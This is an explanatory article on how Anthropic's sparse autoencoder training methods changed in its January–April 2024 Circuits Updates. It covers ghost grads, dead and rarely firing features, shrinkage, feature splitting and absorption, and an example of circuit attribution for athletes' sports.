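# Anthropic's Circuits Updates, January to April 2024: how sparse autoencoder training changed before Scaling Monosemanticity

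## Sparse autoencoders and the state of the method in October 2023

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one. That activity is a long list of numbers with no obvious meaning, and the SAE is meant to rewrite it as a sum of a few parts that a person can name. The technique belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to break a trained network into components that explain how it computes its outputs.

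In October 2023, Anthropic's interpretability team published a long demonstration of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on a tiny language model. From January to April 2024, the team published monthly informal notes on what it had to change in SAE training. In May 2024, it reported using the same method on Claude 3 Sonnet, one of Anthropic's commercial models. Many other groups have since adopted the technique. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) reviews 138 studies of it.

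### Neurons and superposition

Most language models are transformers, which read text as tokens (words or pieces of words). Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward block, or MLP, which processes each token separately. Both blocks read from a running sum, the residual stream, and add their results back to it. The MLP's units are called neurons, and each neuron outputs one number per token, its activation.

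Many neurons in a language model are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. For this reason, looking up which texts make each neuron fire is mostly not enough to understand the model. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, October 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that fires on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. According to the essay *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity*, Geva and colleagues found in 2020 that the neurons they examined in a small language model fired on 3.6 identifiable patterns on average.

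One explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) worked out in detail. It holds that a network has use for more features (properties of the input) than it has neurons, so it represents each feature as a direction, meaning a combination of neurons, rather than as a single neuron. A space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* directions at right angles to each other, but for many more that are nearly at right angles. Because these directions overlap slightly, an active feature makes others look slightly active too, which is called interference. If each feature is absent most of the time, any two are rarely active at once, and a nonlinear step can filter out much of the interference.

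Elhage and colleagues produced the effect in a toy network that compressed five features into two dimensions and then recovered them. The network represented only the two most important features, at right angles, when features were often active. When they were rarely active, it also represented others, which caused some interference. Elhage and colleagues thought it "very unclear" how far the result would carry over to real networks.

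Neurons can be polysemantic even without superposition. The Anthropic team first tried to train language models without superposition by forcing very few neurons to be active at once, but the neurons were still polysemantic. Bricken and colleagues explain why with a single on-off neuron and four equally common, mutually exclusive features A, B, C and D, each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires only on A, the model can predict the next token exactly when A is present, but three tokens remain equally likely the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires on both A and B, two tokens are always equally likely, and the loss is lower, at ln 2, or about 0.69. The team therefore left the language model unchanged and looked for features in its activations after training.

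### How an SAE works

The general name for this search is dictionary learning: find a set of directions such that each activation vector is a sum of only a few of them. An SAE does it with two layers. The encoder computes how active each feature is, and the decoder rebuilds the activation vector from the active features. ("Feature" here means one hidden unit of the SAE together with the direction it writes. Ideally it stands for one property of the text.) In the notation of Bricken and colleagues:

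$$\mathbf{f} = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{b}_d)+\mathbf{b}_e\big), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_d\,\mathbf{f}+\mathbf{b}_d$$

$$\mathcal{L} = \|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2 + \lambda\|\mathbf{f}\|_1$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The first term of the loss is the squared reconstruction error. The second term is the L1 penalty, which is the sum of all feature activations times a weight λ. It pushes most activations to zero.

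For example, an SAE with three features might receive the two-dimensional activation x = (1.2, 1.6). The features have decoder directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and the decoder bias $\mathbf{b}_d$ is zero. The encoder uses the same three directions as its weights, with biases of −1.7, −1.7 and −0.05, so it computes −0.5, −0.1 and 1.95. ReLU turns this into (0, 0, 1.95), so one feature is active. The decoder returns 1.95 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.17, 1.56), and the squared error is 0.03² + 0.04² = 0.0025. With λ = 0.1, the penalty is 0.195 and the total loss is 0.1975.

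The first two features could rebuild the same vector exactly, at strengths 1.2 and 1.6, but the penalty would then be 0.28, so training favours the solution with one feature. The third feature would also rebuild the vector exactly at a strength of 2, but the total loss would be 0.2, slightly more than at 1.95. The penalty therefore keeps active features slightly below the strengths that give the best reconstruction. This effect is called shrinkage, and the team discussed it in February 2024.

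The example also shows why the length of the decoder directions matters. If the third direction could grow to (6, 8), a strength of 0.2 would produce the same output as 2 did before, and the penalty would fall tenfold even though no fewer features were active. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, working in parallel outside Anthropic, normalised their directions to prevent this in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023). Bricken and colleagues also fixed every decoder direction at length one, a constraint the team dropped in April 2024 when it changed the loss.

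The team tried several more powerful dictionary-learning algorithms but chose SAEs, partly because they can handle very large datasets. It also worried that a stronger algorithm might recover features that the language model itself could not access. An SAE seemed less likely to do this because it is built much like an MLP layer. However, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023) had already described SAEs as more fragile than the alternatives and more sensitive to their training settings.

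### The October 2023 experiment

Bricken and colleagues studied a one-layer transformer with a 128-dimensional residual stream and an MLP of 512 neurons. They trained it on 100 billion tokens of the Pile, a public text collection, and then trained SAEs on 8 billion of its MLP activation vectors. The SAEs ranged from 512 features, one per neuron, to 131,072, or 256 per neuron. Most of the analysis concerns one SAE with 4,096 features, which they call A/1.

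Two architectural choices come up again in the later notes. The first is the pre-encoder bias. The SAE subtracts the decoder bias $\mathbf{b}_d$ from its input before encoding and adds it back at the end, so the features only have to describe departures from a typical activation. On toy problems with a known answer, the expected sign that the SAE had the right number of features appeared only after the team added this step. The second choice is to give the encoder and decoder separate weights, whereas Cunningham and colleagues used one matrix for both. Bricken and colleagues found that features with similar decoder directions had encoder directions that tilted away from each other, which helps keep them from firing on each other's inputs.

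During training some features stop activating altogether. A dead feature like this costs computation and contributes nothing. The team's remedy was resampling, which it carried out at steps 25,000, 50,000, 75,000 and 100,000 of a run of one million:

1. Find the features that have not fired in the last 12,500 steps, which is about 100 million activation vectors.
2. Measure the SAE's loss on 819,200 inputs, and draw one input for each dead feature, with a probability proportional to the square of that loss.
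3. Scale the input to length one and make it the feature's new decoder direction.
4. Point the encoder weights the same way, at a fifth of the average length among living features, and set the encoder bias to zero.
5. Reset the optimiser's stored statistics for these weights.

Resampling starts new features on the inputs the SAE reconstructs worst, and starts them weak so they don't disturb the other features. This worked better than doing nothing or restarting dead features at random, but it still caused sudden jumps in the loss, and training diverged when resampling was too frequent. A/1 ended with 168 dead features, which didn't fire on any of 100 million examples.

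Two metrics describe how well a trained SAE performs. L0 is the average number of features active on a token, so a lower L0 means a sparser SAE. Loss recovered compares the language model's prediction loss with the true MLP activations, with the SAE's reconstruction in their place, and with those activations set to zero. It was 79% for A/1, meaning that the reconstruction caused 21% of the loss increase that zeroing the activations caused. An SAE with 131,072 features, the largest size, reached 94.5%. Bricken and colleagues urged considerable caution about these figures. Zeroing a whole layer is a very poor baseline, which makes any replacement look better, and in informal tests they reached similar percentages by training a small MLP from scratch.

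The evidence that the features mean something is better. Adam Jermyn, a co-author, scored the interpretability of 412 samples from 162 features and neurons on a 14-point scale, without knowing which were features and which were neurons. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, where a score of 0 meant he could not form a guess about the meaning. In another test, the team gave Claude a description of a feature or neuron and asked which tokens it should make more likely. Claude was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, where chance is 50%.

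Individual features could be very specific. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which one feature fires, and 98% where it fires strongly. No single neuron picked out Arabic script in this way. A second transformer with a different random seed yielded a very similar feature, with a correlation of 0.91 between their activations.

As a control, the team shuffled the language model's weights and trained an SAE on the resulting network. When Claude predicted activations from descriptions, features from the shuffled model had a higher median score than those from the real one, because so many of them fired on a single token and were easy to describe. Human scoring and the test on output tokens did favour the real model, so automated scores alone are weak evidence. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite later work with randomised models that supports the same warning.

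### Feature splitting

In larger dictionaries, single features were replaced by groups of narrower ones, which Bricken and colleagues call feature splitting. Their clearest example involves base64, a way of writing arbitrary data as letters, digits and a couple of symbols. The SAE with 512 features had one base64 feature, which seemed to fire on every token of base64 strings. The SAE with 4,096 features had three. One tended to fire on letters, another on digits, and the third on strings that decode to readable text, a pattern the team didn't recognize at first. The SAE with 16,384 features had many more base64 features.

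The tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens, explains the digit feature. It would have merged two neighbouring digits into one token, so the token after a lone digit probably isn't a digit.

Bricken and colleagues conjecture that an unlimited dictionary would return some ideal set of features, many of them in tight clusters, and that a smaller SAE gives a coarse summary of that set. *Decomposing language models into understandable components*, Anthropic's plain-language summary, describes the number of features as a "knob" for the resolution at which one views the model. If this is right, the exact dictionary size matters less than the team had feared in May 2023, when it saw no way to tell whether a dictionary was too small or had split a true feature into pieces. But splitting makes an inactive feature harder to interpret because, as Lamsiyah and colleagues note, when several features share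 a concept, the inactivity of one does not show that the information is missing.

### What the paper left unsolved

Besides the dead features, A/1 had 292 that fired on fewer than one token in a million. On a histogram of how often features fire, these formed a separate hump, called the "ultralow density cluster". Almost none of them were interpretable, while almost all of the features in the main hump were. The cluster was a minor problem in small SAEs, but Adly Templeton, Joshua Batson and Tom Henighan wrote in the February 2024 instalment of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* that most features in very wide SAEs ended up in it. Enlarging the dictionary therefore added mostly useless features.

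Neel Nanda, an outside researcher, found the same thing when he repeated the experiment on another one-layer model in *Open source replication and commentary*. More than half of his features fell into a rarely firing cluster. Nearly all the features in that cluster had the same encoder direction, which reappeared when he changed the random seed. He could not say what the direction meant. The Anthropic team proposed an answer in February 2024.

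It was also unclear whether the method would work on larger models. Cunningham and colleagues had found interpretable features in the residual streams of Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, open models with 70 and 410 million parameters. But by their automated measure, the advantage over other methods shrank in later layers and had almost disappeared by the last. Bricken and colleagues calculated that an SAE with 100 features per neuron, on one MLP layer 10,000 neurons wide, would have about 20 billion parameters, and thought that training it might cost more than training the language model itself. Nobody knew how many features or how much data a larger model would need. The Anthropic team also had no measure of success that it trusted more than inspecting the features by hand.

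### The four updates

The *Circuits Updates* of January to April 2024 appeared on the site where the team publishes its papers. Each is a varied collection of short notes. The March update, for instance, includes a study of how a model recalls which sport an athlete plays, a brief list of training methods that no longer helped, and reviews of other groups' work. The research notes list their own authors. Templeton, Henighan, Tom Conerly, Jonathan Marcus and Trenton Bricken appear repeatedly on the notes about SAE training, often with Jermyn and Batson. By April the team had 17 members, and Anthropic estimated that the field had perhaps 50 full-time positions.

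The Anthropic team opens all four updates by asking readers, as it had in May 2023, to treat the results like those of "a colleague sharing some thoughts or preliminary experiments" at a lab meeting, and not as a mature paper. The notes fit that description, since some report an improvement without giving figures, and in the April account of the training method the team says it had not tested every choice separately. When the team changed its mind, as it did about a January proposal for reviving dead features, it left the old note in place and added a line that sends readers to the later one.

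In April 2024, Henighan wrote that the superposition hypothesis, the theory underlying sparse autoencoders, may very well turn out to be false. He compared it to caloric, the fluid that scientists once thought heat was. Caloric does not exist, but Sadi Carnot used the idea to work out the cycle on which the theory of heat engines still rests.

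## January to March 2024: dead features and shrinkage

Resampling worked less well as SAEs grew. By January 2024 the Anthropic team had found that larger SAEs have a larger share of dead features, and that in very large ones more than half can easily be dead even with resampling. The team proposed a replacement for resampling in January, expressed doubts about it in February, and reported in March that it no longer helped. During the same months, the team also tried and failed to eliminate shrinkage.

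### Ghost grads

Ordinary training can't revive a dead feature. ReLU is flat for negative inputs, so no gradient reaches the encoder weights that keep the feature off. Resampling gets around this by overwriting the feature. Ghost grads, which Adam Jermyn and Adly Templeton described in Anthropic's January update, adds a term to the loss that supplies the missing gradient. Each training step then goes as follows:

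1. Run the SAE as usual and compute the residual **r** = **x** − **x̂**, the part of the activation vector that the SAE fails to reconstruct.
2. Count a feature as dead if it has not fired for 2 million tokens. Run the SAE again using only the dead features, with an exponential in place of ReLU.
3. Scale the output of this second pass to half the length of the residual.
4. Compute the squared error between the residual and the scaled output.
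5. Rescale that error to the size of the ordinary reconstruction error, and add it to the loss.

In symbols, with **g** for the activations of the dead features in the second pass:

$$\mathbf{g} = \exp\big(W_e(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{b}_d)+\mathbf{b}_e\big), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{ghost}} = \beta\,\|\mathbf{r}-\gamma W_d\,\mathbf{g}\|_2^2$$

Here γ does the scaling in step 3 and β the scaling in step 5.

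The exponential is always positive and rising, so a dead feature can become stronger only if its pre-activation, the number the encoder computes before ReLU, becomes less negative. Halving the length makes the dead features' output smaller than the residual, so the error tends to fall when they get stronger, and the gradient tends to raise their pre-activations until they fire again. The same gradient turns their decoder directions towards the residual, so they can contribute something useful once they are alive.

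Training treats γ and β as constants when it computes gradients. Otherwise γ would cancel any change in the strength of a lone dead feature, and β would keep the extra term equal to the ordinary error whatever the dead features did.

Suppose the residual is (0, 2) and the only dead feature has the direction (0.6, 0.8) and a pre-activation of −3. ReLU would return zero, but the exponential returns about 0.05. Multiplying by γ, which is about 20, gives an output of (0.6, 0.8) and a squared error of 0.6² + 1.2² = 1.8. If the feature were 10% stronger, with γ unchanged, the output would be (0.66, 0.88) and the error about 1.69, so the gradient pushes the pre-activation up.

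Jermyn and Templeton found that SAEs trained with ghost grads had very few dead features, often none, and performed at least as well as resampled SAEs with the same number of live features. Ghost grads roughly doubled the compute. They argued that this was often worthwhile, because if resampling leaves more than half of a large SAE's features dead, an SAE half the size trained with ghost grads uses about the same compute and has more live features.

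They also called the procedure "a little convoluted". *A note on ghost grads* warns that several independent implementations mistakenly added the decoder bias to the dead features' output, even though the ordinary reconstruction already includes the bias.

In *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* (February 2024), Joseph Bloom released SAEs with about 25,000 features each for a small OpenAI model. Training took 3 hours, versus 20 for an earlier SAE with 50,000 features, and the SAEs for the later layers had no dead features. Bloom gave ghost grads much of the credit. Someone then noticed that his code applied ReLU before the exponential, which again blocks the gradient to the encoder. The later layers had few dead features because he had made the dictionary smaller. After correcting the code, he found that ghost grads did reduce the number of dead features.

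### Why rarely firing features look alike

In February, Templeton, Batson and Henighan discussed the cluster of rarely firing features that Nanda had found sharing an encoder direction. In his cluster, 97.5% of the features had encoder directions with a cosine similarity above 0.95 to the group's average, where 1 means identical. On one input, 95% of the cluster's features fired together. Their decoder directions were scattered, though. When Nanda trained a new SAE that could not use the shared encoder direction, another cluster formed around a different one.

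In Anthropic's February update, Templeton, Batson and Henighan traced the shared direction to a few of the transformer's neurons that are weakly active over the whole dataset. Nearly all features have similar weights on these neurons, but the useful features also have large weights on other neurons, while the rare features have almost no weight anywhere else.

Anthropic hypothesizes that these features never learned a useful decoder direction. When such a feature fires, it adds to the L1 penalty without improving the reconstruction, so the gradient makes it fire less, and its weights on most neurons shrink towards zero.

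The pre-encoder bias keeps the weights on the weakly active neurons from shrinking. After the SAE subtracts this bias, a neuron that barely varies gives the encoder nearly the same nonzero number on every token. If that number is −0.2, a weight of 3 adds −0.6 to the pre-activation, which has the same effect as lowering the feature's encoder bias by 0.6. Each gradient step that weakens the feature therefore lowers its encoder bias and also builds up these weights. Which neurons are weakly active depends on the transformer, which would explain why Nanda found the same direction with a different random seed.

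A commenter on Nanda's post had already suggested that the rare features were gradually dying and were all converging on whichever encoder direction fires least. A feature's weights change only when it fires, so this process slows as the feature gets rarer, and training may end before it finishes. The commenter was puzzled that the rare features in Nanda's SAE did not have especially negative biases. That would make sense if their weights were also helping to keep them from firing, as a negative bias does.

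Templeton and colleagues confirmed some implications of their account on larger models. They concluded that the cluster of rare features was another result of the L1 penalty killing features before they reach a useful direction, which they called "a constant struggle" in SAE training. On this account, rare and dead features have the same cause.

### A bug that lowered the loss

The February update also includes a correction by Tom Conerly. The team's ghost grads code had a bug that marked every feature as dead at the start of training, so for a while it applied ghost grads to all of them. After fixing this, the team found that the SAEs had trained better with the bug, with a lower training loss when counting only reconstruction error and the L1 penalty.

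Conerly reported that ghost grads had been a big improvement on one-layer models but made little difference in initial experiments on larger models. He wrote that the team did not understand well why or when the method helped.

Senthooran Rajamanoharan offered an explanation two months later in Google DeepMind's *Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team* (April 2024), a set of informal notes modelled on Anthropic's. He differentiated the ghost grads loss and found that the gradient for each dead feature grows as the number of dead features falls. This happens because the method scales the combined output of all dead features to the same length, however many there are. In the example above, one feature supplies the whole output. If 100 identical dead features supplied it together, each would contribute a hundredth of the output and get a hundredth of the gradient. The last dead feature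 in a wide SAE can therefore receive an update orders of magnitude larger than if many others were also dead. Rajamanoharan saw no reason why reviving one feature should depend on how many others are dead.

Rajamanoharan's fix was to multiply the ghost grads loss by the fraction of features that are dead (0.1 if 10% are dead), which consistently improved the results. The fix may also explain why Anthropic's bug helped. With the original loss, SAEs got steadily better as he extended the period in which all features counted as dead from zero to 100,000 steps, but with the corrected loss, the length of that period hardly mattered. He conjectured that marking every feature as dead had helped by reducing the gradient each feature received, which the correction does anyway.

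Google DeepMind's comparison of ghost grads with resampling was less favourable to ghost grads than Anthropic's. The original version did better than training with no remedy for dead features, but at a given L0 it typically recovered less of the language model's loss than resampling did. The corrected version performed about as well as resampling on models from a single layer up to Pythia-2.8B. The two teams' comparisons were not quite the same, because Jermyn and Templeton at Anthropic compared SAEs with equal numbers of live features.

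Rajamanoharan also simplified the method and made it safer:

- Removing the final rescaling (β) had little effect on the results.
- Training sometimes diverged when a supposedly dead feature fired strongly, because the exponential of a large positive number is enormous. Capping the exponential at one stopped this.
- Each update took about 50% longer, not twice as long, and total training time rose by less because loading the data also takes time.

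He could not explain why resampling did comparatively better on the activations of MLP neurons while ghost grads did comparatively better on the MLP layer's output, since the output is just a linear transformation of the activations plus a constant. Google DeepMind kept resampling as its default.

*On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) partly answers Conerly's question about when ghost grads helps. It separates features that are dead because of the geometry of the data from features that die during training, for example because the sparsity penalty or learning rate is too high. Ghost grads partly helped with deaths during training but not with the geometric kind. Subtracting the mean from the data fixed the geometric kind.

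### February's other changes

The February update also listed several smaller changes that had improved the team's SAEs. Google DeepMind tested three of them and adopted one.

One change concerned Adam, the standard optimiser for neural networks. Adam updates each weight using a running average of recent gradients, and a setting called beta1 controls how much past gradients count in that average. At 0, only the current gradient counts. A feature that seldom fires gets a gradient only occasionally, and with a high beta1 its weights keep moving long after it last fired. This may be one reason a lower value helps. Google DeepMind usually got better results with beta1 at 0 than at 0.99, and never worse ones, so it made 0 its default.

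Another change let decoder directions have a length of at most one, instead of exactly one. The L1 penalty should still push useful features up to the limit, since longer directions make the penalty smaller. This pressure doesn't apply to useless features, so length might show which features are worth keeping. With a small amount of weight decay (a steady pull of all weights towards zero), Google DeepMind found two groups of features, one with lengths close to one and the other with shorter lengths. The groups roughly matched how much removing a feature worsened the reconstruction. But the looser constraint made the SAEs neither better nor worse.

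The third change removed the pre-encoder bias, the same bias that Templeton and colleagues had blamed for the shared encoder direction. An SAE without it can compute exactly the same function, because

$$W_e(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{b}_d)+\mathbf{b}_e = W_e\mathbf{x}+(\mathbf{b}_e-W_e\mathbf{b}_d),$$

and a different encoder bias can absorb the last term. The pre-encoder bias can therefore matter only through its effect on training. Google DeepMind found that removing it made results slightly worse with beta1 at 0.99 and made little difference with beta1 at 0. Since removal never helped, it kept the bias. Anthropic left it out of its April recipe.

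### Shrinkage and the tanh penalty

The L1 penalty also affects the features that survive. Suppose an activation vector consists of one feature at strength *a*, along a direction of length one that the SAE has learned perfectly. If the SAE assigns it an activation *f*, the loss is

$$(a-f)^2+\lambda f.$$

The derivative with respect to *f* is −2(*a* − *f*) + λ, which is zero at

$$f = a-\frac{\lambda}{2}.$$

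With λ = 5, a feature with a true strength of 10 gets an activation of 7.5. The reduction is 2.5 for any feature stronger than that, so 100 becomes 97.5 and 3 becomes 0.5. Weaker features get an activation of zero. How often the feature occurs makes no difference in this simple case, because a rarer feature contributes proportionally less to both terms of the loss.

Jermyn, Templeton, Batson and Trenton Bricken came to believe that shrinkage was part of the reason why their SAEs recovered less of the MLP's loss than they had hoped. In the February update they described an attempt to fix it by replacing the L1 penalty on each activation *x* with

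$$\frac{A}{B}\tanh(Bx).$$

The slope of this function is *A* at zero, so a feature on the edge of firing is pushed towards zero as strongly as under an L1 penalty with λ = *A*. The curve flattens for large activations, and the push almost disappears. With *A* = 5 and *B* = 1, the slope at an activation of 10 is about 0.00000004, so a feature with a true strength of 10 keeps almost all of it. The penalty adds nearly the same amount for each active feature, however strong it is, which is close to penalising L0 directly.

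SAEs trained with the tanh penalty had a better trade-off between the usual metrics, L0 and loss recovered, often by a wide margin, but their features were much harder to interpret. The team traced this to a large number of features that fired very often, with the most frequent firing on more than 10% of tokens.

A feature that fires on a large share of tokens barely raises L0, the average number of features active per token. One that fires on 10% of tokens adds only 0.1. Bloom had found the same problem on GPT-2 small, where such features greatly improved reconstruction but generally seemed uninterpretable, and had made the statistics of some earlier runs look deceptively good.

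The team varied *A* and *B* over a wide range and tried small changes to the architecture, but could not get rid of the frequent features. One theory was that L1 keeps features rare because it continues to penalise them when they fire strongly. In the simplest version of this theory, only the total push towards lower activations matters, so a strong enough tanh penalty should also have eliminated the frequent features, but it did not. The team set the tanh penalty aside, although Conerly, Cunningham and colleagues returned to one in January 2025.

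Jermyn and colleagues still expected that recovering most of the loss would require solving shrinkage. They were more hopeful about a result from outside Anthropic, which suggested that one could train an SAE normally and then fine-tune some of its parameters without a sparsity penalty. In April the team still listed shrinkage as something to improve.

### The March withdrawal

In Anthropic's March update, Templeton, Conerly, Jonathan Marcus and Henighan reported that ghost grads, setting beta1 to 0, and pruning (another of February's changes) no longer brought meaningful improvements. The three methods had improved training at the time, but the team had since made other changes, including bug fixes, that lowered the loss and made them redundant. Because these changes came together, the March note does not show which of them mattered. The team held back the details until it had checked them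 further, and published its new recipe in April. That recipe included neither ghost grads nor resampling, because fewer than 1% of features were dead at the end of training.

Other groups continued to use extra loss terms to prevent dead features. According to *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026), the major public recipes for SAEs include such a term or an equivalent, although Anthropic's April recipe is an exception. The paper also describes training standard SAEs without the term on 50 million tokens of activations from Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. Between 54% and 69% of the features were dead at the three layers tested.

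## January to April 2024: features in larger models

The October 2023 results came from a one-layer transformer, where the MLP's output goes almost straight into the next-token prediction. Features there could do little except make some tokens more likely. In a deeper model, later layers can build on what earlier layers compute, so other kinds of features were possible.

### Eight layers, then billions of parameters

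In Anthropic's January update, Jermyn, Conerly, Bricken and Templeton described SAEs trained on the MLP activations of an 8-layer transformer. Features in the last layer looked much like those of the one-layer model. They fired in simple situations, often on a single token, and predicted plausible next tokens. Earlier layers had more abstract features, such as one for text with strong negative emotions. Layers 4 to 6 seemed to the team to have the most high-level features, though they had not counted carefully.

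Layer 4 had features for causes of death and for countries taking actions. A layer 5 feature fired on the comma between an "if" clause and its consequence, and a layer 6 feature fired on descriptions of conflicts between people. Layer 7 had features for Hebrew, Swedish and email spam. Many of the listed features concern violence, sex or anger because the team was looking for features relevant to safety, so the list does not show what is typical of the model. The team had only moderate confidence in its labels and compared them to a biologist's field notes.

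By then the team had also trained SAEs on models with billions of parameters. Many of the features in these models were multilingual, including one that fired on the concept of uniqueness in many languages. Phrases in different languages often share no tokens, so a feature like this seems to respond to meaning more than wording. The results were preliminary, and the team did not say what share of the features were multilingual.

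### The missing elbow

Before it turned to language models, the team tried dictionary learning on small image classifiers, which it expected to be easier. It trained networks with one to three layers of 16 to 64 neurons to classify MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, then ran several dictionary-learning algorithms on their activations. It published the results in January.

The features often stood for individual digits, with several features for different ways of drawing the same digit. These features also made the network more likely to answer with the matching digit. The networks seemed to compare each image with a set of templates. Only a few templates fit any one image, so a network could store many of them in superposition with little interference. The team found no features for parts of digits, such as lines and loops, though it had thought it might.

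The team had also hoped to find an "elbow" in the reconstruction error, but none appeared. If a network used exactly 200 features, for example, one might expect the error to fall quickly until the dictionary had 200 features and slowly after that. To get a low error, the team needed either about as many features as there were images or many active features per image. The templates might therefore just be clusters of similar images, although their effect on the output suggested otherwise.

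The team saw the same pattern in its work on language models. The features were interpretable, but the team had no clear evidence that they were the "true features" or that it had found all of them. It left open whether features are the actual units of the network or only a useful abstraction.

### Has an SAE found all the features?

Feature splitting makes this question hard to answer. When one base64 feature becomes three in a larger SAE, the smaller SAE may have missed information, or both SAEs may represent the same information at different levels of detail.

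Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, told these cases apart by adding a feature from a larger SAE to a smaller one. If the reconstruction improves, the smaller SAE was missing that information. If it gets worse, the smaller SAE already had the information and the added feature duplicates it. They compared eight SAEs for GPT-2 small, with 768 to 98,304 features, and two for Gemma 2 2B, and found features of both kinds. Testing every combination would have taken too long, so they mostly sorted features by how closely their decoder directions matched any in the smaller SAE.

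Some features in the larger SAEs resembled several features in the smaller one at once. Leask and colleagues explain this with an example of three colours and three shapes. A small SAE might learn six features, one for each colour and one for each shape, and use two of them to describe a blue square. A larger SAE might learn all nine combinations and use only one. This reduces the L1 penalty, so the larger SAE gets a lower loss without learning anything new about colours or shapes. If the "blue" and "square" features are at right angles and each has a strength of 1, their combined penalty is 2λ. A single "blue square" feature produces the same output at a strength of √2, for a penalty of about 1.41λ.

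To find such combinations in a real model, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first. It decomposed a feature for Einstein into features including "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". They concluded that larger SAEs are unlikely to produce a unique and complete list of indivisible features, and they advise choosing the size that suits the task. This is evidence against the hope that ever larger SAEs would approach an ideal set of features, although the researchers are unsure whether such a set exists.

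Broad features in large SAEs can also fail to activate on some of the inputs they seem to represent, which is called feature absorption. *A is for Absorption* (2024) describes an SAE with one feature for words starting with S and another for the word "short". Since "short" always starts with S, the SAE can use one fewer active feature by including "starts with S" in the direction for "short" and leaving the general feature off on that word.

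In *Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Noa Nabeshima followed a similar case through SAEs of different sizes for a small language model trained on children's stories. In the SAE with 300 features, one feature fired on female names and on words such as "she" and "girl". In the SAE with 1,000, a very similar feature often did not fire on "Lily" and "Sue", which had their own features. In the SAE with 25,000, the closest match fired only on variants of "she". Someone looking only at the activations of the largest SAE could not tell that the model treats these names as female.

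To address this, Nabeshima trains the SAE so that its early features must also reconstruct the input without the later ones. A general feature then can't rely on a separate "Lily" feature to cover that name. With this method, an SAE with 25,000 features kept a feature whose activations correlated at 0.98 with those of the original feature for female words. Reconstruction was slightly worse, often comparable to that of an ordinary SAE 0.4 times the size, and some absorption seemed to remain.

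A larger SAE may not keep the features that a researcher cares about. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* checked 22 safety-related features from a Claude 3 Sonnet SAE with 1 million features and found related features for only 7 of them in an SAE with 34 million. The comparison used short descriptions of the features, so it may have missed some matches.

SAEs may learn different features partly because training stops too early. *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2026) compared SAEs that differed only in their random seed, on a small transformer for arithmetic modulo 113. Reconstruction stopped improving by epoch 20, but the SAEs' decoder directions kept becoming more similar to each other for over 1,000 epochs. The average cosine similarity between best-matching directions reached 0.73, 2.44 times the figure for random dictionaries. Low reconstruction error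 therefore doesn't reliably show that the features have stopped changing.

### From one sentence to a circuit

Features can help researchers find a circuit, the set of components that produces some behaviour, even if they aren't the only correct units of analysis. Researchers usually find circuits by collecting hundreds or thousands of examples and disabling parts of the model in turn. In Anthropic's March update, Joshua Batson, Brian Chen and Andy Jones showed how to use features to start from a single sentence, "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of".

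They used an 18-layer model with an SAE on the residual stream at layer 9. For each feature active on the token "Jordan", they computed an attribution score:

$$\text{attr}_i = a_i\,\mathbf{d}_i\cdot\nabla_{\mathbf{x}}\mathcal{L}$$

Here $a_i$ is the feature's activation and $\mathbf{d}_i$ is its decoder direction. $\mathcal{L}$ is the difference between the model's scores for "basketball" and "golf" as the next word, rather than a training loss. The gradient measures how a small change to the residual stream at "Jordan" affects that difference. If a feature has an activation of 5, and moving one unit along its direction raises the difference by 0.4, its attribution is 2. Removing the feature should lower the difference by about 2. Comparing two sports leaves out features that make every sport more likely.

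One feature scored clearly higher than the rest. The texts on which it fired most strongly included basketball terms such as "layup", "half-court" and "point guard". The same method found a baseball feature for Babe Ruth and a tennis feature for Serena Williams. By layer 9, the model had evidently retrieved the athlete's sport and stored it at the name.

Another feature, which fired on the ends of names such as "Judas Priest", had a significant attribution for Jordan and Ruth but not for Williams. Batson and colleagues guessed that the model could link "Serena" to tennis without her surname but needed the full names of the other two to identify their sports. They checked this by giving the model a handful of athletes' first names with the surname "Smith". The model still predicted the same sport in exactly the cases where the "Judas Priest" feature had a low attribution.

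The next step was to find the attention heads that move the sport from the name to the end of the sentence. An attention head multiplies what it reads by a fixed matrix before writing it to the residual stream, and a final matrix turns the residual stream into a score for every token. Multiplying the basketball feature's direction by both matrices shows which tokens a head would promote if it read that feature. Many heads promoted basketball over golf, and the five strongest were in layers 11, 13 and 14. The same heads promoted baseball words for the baseball feature and tennis words for the tennis feature.

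This broadly agreed with earlier work by Nanda and others, who had used about 1,500 athletes. But attribution is only a linear estimate, and the March update says in a review of related research that such estimates are not always accurate.

### Predicting a later activation

An SAE describes activations at one point in a model, but not how the model computed them. In the January update, Templeton, Batson, Jermyn and Chris Olah, who leads the team, proposed training a similar sparse network to take the activations at one point and predict those at a later point. They tried three versions:

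- predicting the MLP neurons' outputs from their inputs
- predicting what the whole MLP layer adds to the residual stream from what it reads there
- predicting the output of an attention layer from its input

The two MLP versions produced interpretable features, but the team could not say whether these features were better or worse than those of ordinary SAEs. The team had barely begun work on the attention version.

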